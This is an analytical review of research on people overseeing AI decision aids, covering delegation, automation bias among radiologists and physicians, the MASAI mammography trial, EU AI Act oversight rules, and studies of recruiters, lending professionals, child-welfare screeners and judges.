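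People are also not good at deciding which tasks to give to an AI. University of Cologne's *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence* describes experiments in which people classified images and could hand some of them to an AI that was better than they were. Delegating improved their results, but they still did no better than the AI alone. They could have beaten every other arrangement by handing over the right images, but they misjudged which ones were hard for them, even when they tried to delegate well. The best results came when the AI handed people the images it was unsure about.

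That solution needs an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and GPT-5-mini's was a poor one in Xu and colleagues' study. They also split each question into smaller ones and gave people those on which the model had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and lowered it by 42 on graduate-level science questions. It made no difference to detecting deception, because the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about and not whether someone was being deceptive. The study had only 122 test questions from eight sources, so the individual figures are rough.

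Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose a method in which people don't have to judge the AI's advice because they never see it. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides. They simulated this method by combining answers that people had already given without AI. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 points on average.

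When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people receiving advice. When the AI was wrong, the second person overruled it only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people receiving advice. The method therefore gives less protection against the AI's errors, but it does better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so it takes more labor than advising one person. A fairer test would also give the advised group a second opinion. The method depends on people being reasonably good at the task. When the AI explained its advice, the advised group did better than the method in 3 of 16 comparisons, all on hotel reviews that people alone judged correctly only 51% of the time. Even where the method works, it may still not beat both the person and the AI working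 alone. In datasets where advised people did worse than the AI, the method narrowed the gap.

### What groups lose when everyone asks the same AI

Groups of people are also more accurate when their answers are independent. If five people are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time, because usually fewer than three are wrong at once. If they all follow the same AI, they all make its mistakes.

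Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* with a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. In the experiments, AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike. They lost some of their "unique human knowledge", meaning what a person knows that the AI doesn't. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

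Both can happen at once, as in this invented example. People are right 70% of the time alone, and the AI is right 80% of the time. In the middle column, each person adopts the AI's answer on a random half of the questions and uses their own judgement on the rest.

| Who decides | Without the AI | Each follows the AI half the time | Everyone always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 75% | 80% |
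| Majority of 5 | 83.7% | 82.6% | 80% |
| Majority of 11 | 92.2% | 82.8% | 80% |

Each individual does better with the AI, but the groups do worse, and the larger group loses more because it had more independent judgements to begin with. In the middle column, the larger group benefits very little from its size. When the AI is wrong, on average half of the group's answers copy the same error, and adding members does not cancel it out.

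*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* reports an experiment in which 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their estimates after seeing those of others. Their estimates became less diverse, which undermined the accuracy of the group's combined estimate. A shared AI could have the same effect on people who never meet.

The loss matters only when people combine several judgements, as they do on hiring panels, on investment committees and in second readings of scans. Experiments that measure one person at a time, and meta-analyses that pool them, would show only the gain in individual accuracy.

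The groups in the simulation followed one AI, but an AI can also join a group as an independent member. The German science news service idw reports that, in a study of written medical cases, combining several people with several AIs gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AIs made different errors. Fügener and colleagues suggest giving each person personalised advice, so that the AI corrects them without pushing everyone towards the same answer. In their results, this worked well for both individuals and groups.

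## Do doctors catch an AI's errors?

Doctors should have a better chance of catching an AI's errors than online workers answering quiz questions, who have little chance of knowing where the AI goes wrong. Doctors train for years on the kind of case the AI is judging and can usually look at the same image or patient record. Medicine also has the best controlled evidence on experts who review AI output, including a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

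### Wrong suggestions on scans

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion from what the radiologists believed was a newly developed AI. The researchers had simulated the AI. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the AI seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

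| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms.

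The radiologists never read mammograms without suggestions, so we don't know how accurate they would have been alone. Right suggestions probably helped them, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. But someone who ignored the suggestions would have scored about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, provided the mammograms were equally difficult, and none of the three groups came close to that. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, and radiologists may respond differently to a real product that errs less often.

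*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI's marks and once without. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a normal widening where an artery branches. Inexperienced radiologists rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced radiologists and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

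Each of these groups had only three radiologists, so the result for the very experienced ones could easily differ in a larger sample. The type of advice may also have helped them. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a scan and dismiss it, but a BI-RADS category doesn't show what it is based on.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

Doctors now also consult general chatbots, which can be wrong while sounding fluent and convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training protects doctors from being misled. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as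 conventional medical resources. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

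These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not affect scores on those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice the average, or 28 points for reasoning. On the same assumption, physicians still named the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases with wrong advice, so they checked some of the advice, but far from all of it.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, and the term fits this setting better than most because the physicians had the case description and other references in front of them. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Physicians who saw planted errors did worse than those who got good advice, but part of that difference may come from the good advice helping the second group. Every participant had taken the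 course, so the trial also can't show whether training helped, only that 20 hours of it did not prevent the problem.

An error that researchers plant in AI advice doesn't depend on the model, so the model's age matters less here than in a test of accuracy. Newer models are still starting to appear in these trials. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested whether a behavioural nudge leads doctors to match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1.

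### Radiologists who had good predictions and did no better

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's health system. The researchers varied whether a radiologist saw an AI's probability for each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four combinations, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average judgement of five chest specialists as the right answer.

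The AI's predictions were closer to the specialists' judgement than the estimates of 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw these predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' judgement. Seeing the clinical history moved their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' judgement.

The AI's average effect was near zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave a middling one. They also improved on cases they had been unsure about without the AI, and got worse on cases where they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

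To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a rational reader who combines both sources of information correctly. They worked in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and estimated two weights:

log-odds after advice = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × log-odds before advice

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. A rational reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to them. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight a rational reader would. This is close to the 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated for online workers with a different method.

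Radiologists who only gave the AI's prediction too little weight would still have improved, though by less than they could have, so that mistake alone does not explain why some readings got worse. The model that fitted the data best also includes correlation neglect, meaning that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

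Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist who has seen the X-ray puts the chance at 40%, and the AI gives a probability of 30%. The AI's estimate is based on the same X-ray and is lower, so it gives the radiologist no reason to raise their own. But a radiologist who mistakenly treats the 30% as independent evidence will count it in favour of the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises from 40% to 50%. Similarly, in the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, where the rational reader would have lowered them.

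This helps reconcile the experiment with those of Dratsch and Qazi, in which doctors followed advice too readily. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not have solved their problem, since they would have given more weight to evidence they were already counting twice. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists behaved, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists using AI.

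About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI's predictions. According to reanalyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. One limitation is that the study measured accuracy by agreement with five specialists, so a radiologist who was right when the specialists were wrong would score lower. But the results held when the researchers defined the right answer in several other ways.

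Radiologists may use an AI differently when their own patients' care depends on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines a deployed AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists accepted some of its findings and rejected others. Their agreement with it was uneven and changed over time, and lasting differences remained between individuals. The study interprets this as active judgement. But radiologists who exercise judgement can still overrule the AI in the wrong cases, and patterns of agreement alone don't show whether they did.

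### When the chatbot alone scores higher

Agarwal's radiologists would mostly have done better to copy the AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to diagnose written cases either with conventional resources only or with GPT-4 as well. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% without the chatbot and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it (confidence interval 2 to 30).

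The physicians who had GPT-4 therefore used little of what it could offer, which is under-reliance, at least on these cases. But the researchers wrote the prompt for the model's solo attempt, so the comparison also reflects how well they and the physicians prompted it. A written case also makes the chatbot's task easier, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to include. In practice a doctor has to do that, and Agarwal's result for clinical history suggests that the information doctors gather can improve a decision more than an AI's prediction does.

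### A screening trial that divided the work

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular mammography screening, and two radiologists normally read each examination. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University compared this double reading with a procedure that used a commercial AI. They randomly assigned 105,934 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022 to one of the two.

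Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the AI-supported procedure, in which the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots on the images. The software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, radiologists were told to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

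The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. They include cancers that the radiologists missed and those that grew quickly afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues and counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

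| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and practically the same number of false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was also significantly higher with AI.

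The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI made them rarer. The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates this evidence. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that halving the readings did not make interval cancers much more common.

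The AI group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should make the two groups equally likely to develop cancer, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them earlier may make treatment easier or save lives, but some might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues report, reassuringly, that most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that low-grade growths confined to the milk ducts, which are the least likely to become dangerous, did not increase. Later screening rounds should show whether the AI group has correspondingly fewer cancers left to find.

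### Why sorting differs from advising

In Dratsch's study, radiologists received a suggested answer for every mammogram and had to decide whether to believe it. MASAI used AI mainly to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. If the AI gave a healthy woman a high score, the error took up a second radiologist's time. One radiologist still examined the images of a woman with cancer who was given a low score, and could find the tumour. The workload fell because the AI replaced the second reader in about nine out of ten examinations, so each woman's images were read an average of 1.15 times instead of about twice.

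Hiding the marks also helped radiologists form their own view first, as in the judge-advisor procedure, and the marks could then draw their attention to anything they had missed. But radiologists saw the risk score from the start, so their first view was not fully independent of the AI. A low score might lead them to look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that researchers are still studying how the AI changes the reading of low-risk and high-risk cases.

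The trial does show that doctors can dismiss an AI's false alarms. About 30% of examinations, or nearly 16,000, scored 8 or more and so could carry marks, but radiologists called back only 1,110 women. They must have cleared more than nine in ten of the high-scoring examinations despite the AI's score, and the number of unnecessary call-backs did not rise noticeably. This is an easier test than Dratsch's, because a mark only prompts the radiologist to look again, and radiologists who screen for a disease that affects fewer than one woman in a hundred know that most suspicious spots are harmless.

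MASAI tested the whole procedure at once, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the sorting, the marks or the instruction to call back the highest-risk women. Radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, which demonstrates augmentation, but the trial can't show synergy because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. Agarwal's calculations support leaving many cases to the AI alone, but in MASAI at least one radiologist read every examination. The trial also used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced. Where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, there would be no second reading to eliminate.

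### Detection without AI after routine use

To catch an AI's errors, doctors must still be able to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this ability declined at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

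The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 patients). In the three months after, it was 22.4% (145 of 648) in colonoscopies done without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

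The study was observational, and other things besides the AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The later patients may have differed in ways that the researchers did not record. Doctors may also have worked faster, but the data do not include how long they spent examining the bowel. The centres with the highest rates at the start also saw the largest falls, which would happen to some extent by chance alone.

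The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% at the same centres before they had any AI. Twenty randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points on average, so if only unaided work had suffered, the AI-assisted rate should have been well above the old one. Something else, such as the heavier workload, may have lowered detection in all examinations, with or without AI. Alternatively, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their comparison groups were also using it on other days and had become worse without it.

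Whatever the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for a decline within three months. Budzyń and colleagues discount other trends by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in so short a time. The same reasoning counts against a loss of skill through AI. A loss of attention is more plausible, and they cite experiments in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI to detect polyps, and found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. The decline did not extend to advanced adenomas, the most worrying growths, which doctors found at a rate of about 0.06 per examination in both periods.

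Their suggestion about comparison groups applies to MASAI too. The same radiologists read both groups' mammograms and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. If working with the AI made them less attentive when reading without it, the comparison group's detection rate of 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women would be too low and the AI's advantage too large. Comparing that rate with the rate in the same clinics before the trial would help show whether this happened.

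## Does human oversight work in hiring, lending and public decisions?

Lawmakers rely on recruiters, loan officers and public officials to catch an AI's errors and stop it from discriminating. But unlike doctors, who can usually look at the same scan as the AI and order another test, these reviewers often have only a short file and may never learn whether their decision was right.

### What European law requires

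The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* web page, requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that rule for police, border and asylum authorities.

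Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no test of whether oversight is effective, such as a share of errors that overseers must catch, and does not mention how much time they need per case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes responsibility for reducing automation bias as unevenly divided between the providers who supply a system and the deployers who use it. A provider can warn a loan officer about over-reliance, but the bank decides how many files the officer must review each day.

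These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI embedded in products, such as medical devices, the industry federation Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028. So in October 2026 the Article 14 duties do not yet apply to an employer's screening software or a bank's credit score. The EU's older data protection regulation, the GDPR, does apply, and it gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

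### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) argues that these policies do more harm than good. It surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

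Green thinks that none of these approaches provides reliable protection. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without looking at it. Officials with real discretion tend to choose the wrong recommendations to override. "Meaningful" involvement usually means that overseers can override the system, understand it and avoid over-relying on it. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and told to verify the output. Drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, he adds that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction.

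Green argues that requiring human oversight makes matters worse if people can't do it, because officials approve flawed systems in the belief that someone will correct them. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

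Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who choose an algorithm to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use an unreliable system. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval.

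### Replies to Green

One reply is that oversight has purposes other than accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. On this view, a loan officer who never improves on the AI's predictions may still be worth having, because a rejected applicant can ask that officer for reasons and explain unusual circumstances. Green's point about blame is the main problem with this reply. A loan officer who can't change the system, or has no time to depart from its predictions, can listen to the applicant but can't do much about the decision.

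Another reply is that oversight sometimes works. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, mentions child-welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and drivers who took over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations. But the researchers also say that oversight often fails. In their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers want the Act to require tests of human oversight, which in practice is close to Green's demand for evidence.

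Bainbridge's argument is also limited to situations where the AI is better than the person in all cases. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, people who were better than the AI improved further with its advice. Someone who is worse on average could also contribute if they can recognise when the AI fails. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but doubts that it could remove the problem.

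### When overriding improves the result

Some regulators treat overrides as evidence that oversight is real. Green cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. But an override rate, like a switch rate, does not show whether the reviewer or the algorithm was right.

On yes/no decisions, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of the rejected recommendations were wrong. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *w* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and *r* the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides. Accuracy after the review is

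*a* + (1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × *r*

This is higher than *a* only if *w* / *r* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*). If the AI is right 75% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 3 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 85% the factor is 5.7, and at 99% it is 99.

Suppose an AI is right on 85 of 100 applications, and a reviewer rejects 6 of its 15 wrong recommendations and 9 of its 85 right ones. The reviewer has some skill, rejecting wrong recommendations at nearly four times the rate of right ones, but accuracy still falls from 85% to 82% because 9 of the 15 rejections are mistakes. Similarly, when the savings bank's 27 bankers overrode the loan AI, they were right less than half the time.

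The calculation treats wrongly rejecting an applicant and wrongly accepting one as equally bad. If wrongly rejecting an applicant is much worse, a reviewer can do good by overruling rejections even when most of them are correct.

### Recruiters with a more accurate AI

A more accurate AI may also make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a simple model in which checking an application takes effort but always reveals the right answer, so recruiters check only when the risk of error is high enough to justify the effort. If they check when that risk exceeds 20%, they check the recommendations of an AI that is right 75% of the time and make no mistakes. When the AI is right 85% of the time, they accept its recommendations without checking and make mistakes in 15% of cases, so the more accurate AI leads to worse decisions.

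To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters on a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, and the results come from the other 32. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

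Dell'Acqua registered two measures of accuracy in advance. One is the share of correct decisions, and the other is a score from 1 to 10 that also depends on confidence, so a confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one. The figures below add the estimated effect of each AI to the average without AI.

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application |
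|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The paper concludes that recruiters with the 85% AI were less accurate than those with the 75% AI. The difference in correct decisions is 1 point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the confidence-weighted score is larger, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time per application than those with the 75% AI, but not significantly less than those with no AI, so there is little sign that the 85% AI made them less careful than they would have been alone. The clearest change is that the 75% AI made recruiters spend longer on each application, perhaps because they knew it was often wrong.

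Recruiters with the AI that was 85% accurate would have done better to follow it more. They were more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the AI, and if the table's figures are taken at face value, only about 30% of their overrides were right. A regression in Dell'Acqua's paper suggests the opposite, that following the AI more often lowered the confidence-weighted score. But the regression assumes that the two groups differed only in how often they followed the advice, when one group also had better advice.

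It is uncertain what share of recommendations the 75% group followed. Someone who ignored that AI and was right 72% of the time would match its recommendations on about 61% of applications if the person's errors and the AI's were unrelated. A share of 53% would imply that these recruiters caught almost all of the AI's errors, which is hard to believe because they were wrong on more than a quarter of applications when working alone.

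That unaided accuracy also explains why the model fits the experiment poorly. In the model, checking always gives the right answer, but in the experiment it gave the right answer less often than the AI that was 85% accurate. An employer with these recruiters and this AI would make fewer errors by following the AI than by choosing a worse one to keep the recruiters alert. The argument for a worse AI is stronger where a careful reviewer can find the right answer.

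Dell'Acqua reports that the benefit of the 75% accurate AI came mainly from experienced recruiters, whose accuracy rose by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced ones. With the nearly perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained less than the others, 10.9 points compared with 16.8. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

Article 14 also aims to protect fundamental rights, so overseers should stop an AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether overseers do this.

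First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI. Both used applicants' age, education, income and interview score, but the "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, while the "fair" one did not.

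The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking and randomly assigned them to work alone, with the fair AI or with the generic one. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed or how much that applicant had repaid. The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would not.

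The professionals gave the two AIs' grades about the same weight. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the grades were far apart, they picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

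The generic AI changed whom the professionals chose. Those working alone favoured women and Germans, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The generic AI itself strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

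The EU Policy Lab (2025), in its summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim better than the second. Because the professionals followed the generic AI only loosely, their choices were probably less biased against women than the AI's grades. But they do not seem to have been correcting for discrimination, since they discounted the fair AI's grades just as much.

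Pay may explain part of this, since the professionals earned more for choosing applicants who performed well and nothing for treating them equally. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. The experiment may therefore show what overseers do when their employer rewards performance, not whether they could detect discrimination if that were their job. The warning and the power to override resemble two of Article 14's requirements, but they were not enough to prevent discrimination.

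### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best-known evidence in favour of oversight comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. When someone reports a concern about a child, county staff decide whether to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. Green, who is otherwise sceptical of oversight, acknowledges that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

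The fault let researchers observe real decisions made with accidentally wrong advice, by staff with their usual workload and responsibilities. It also shows that an experienced worker can limit the damage from a broken system without knowing it is broken. Staff who relied mainly on the details of the report would have departed from faulty scores more often without suspecting a fault.

Technical faults may be the easiest errors for staff to resist, because an arbitrarily wrong score is likely to conflict with the rest of the file. If scores were too high for poor families in general, staff who also assumed that poor families were higher risk might not notice. The study also compared decisions with corrected scores, which are themselves predictions, so it can't show that every override was right for the child.

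### Judges who depart from risk scores

American judges often see a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. Judges frequently reject the algorithm's advice, whereas London police officers in a study that Green cites thought a facial-recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. In research from several jurisdictions that Green summarises, judges overrode recommendations to release defendants, so more people stayed in jail than the tool advised. Some studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

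A higher detention rate does not by itself show that the overrides were mistakes, since a judge may know of a threat that the score leaves out. Mistakes are hard to identify because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended or missed a court date if released. The racial difference is stronger evidence against the overrides, although there too judges may have seen relevant facts missing from the score.

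Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) developed a statistical method to deal with these missing outcomes and applied it to bail decisions. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, so full automation would lose the benefit of their judgment.

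### What separates the cases

Overseers can add most when they have information the AI lacks. In Allegheny, staff had the report about the child as well as the score. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same information. The professionals later said that their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them no opportunity to do, so it may understate what they contribute at work. Judges have more information about a defendant than a risk score uses, yet most of them still used their discretion badly. Angelova and colleagues found some evidence that the better judges relied more on relevant information and reacted less to striking events. Green adds that seeing a risk score leads people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, which could make them neglect the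 additional information they are supposed to contribute.

There is less evidence about time, because none of these studies varied it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters took about 20 seconds per application when working alone. Those with the 75% AI took 10 seconds longer and were about 3 points more accurate, but the gain may have come from the AI's advice rather than the extra time. More time is unlikely to help if the file lacks the information needed to decide.

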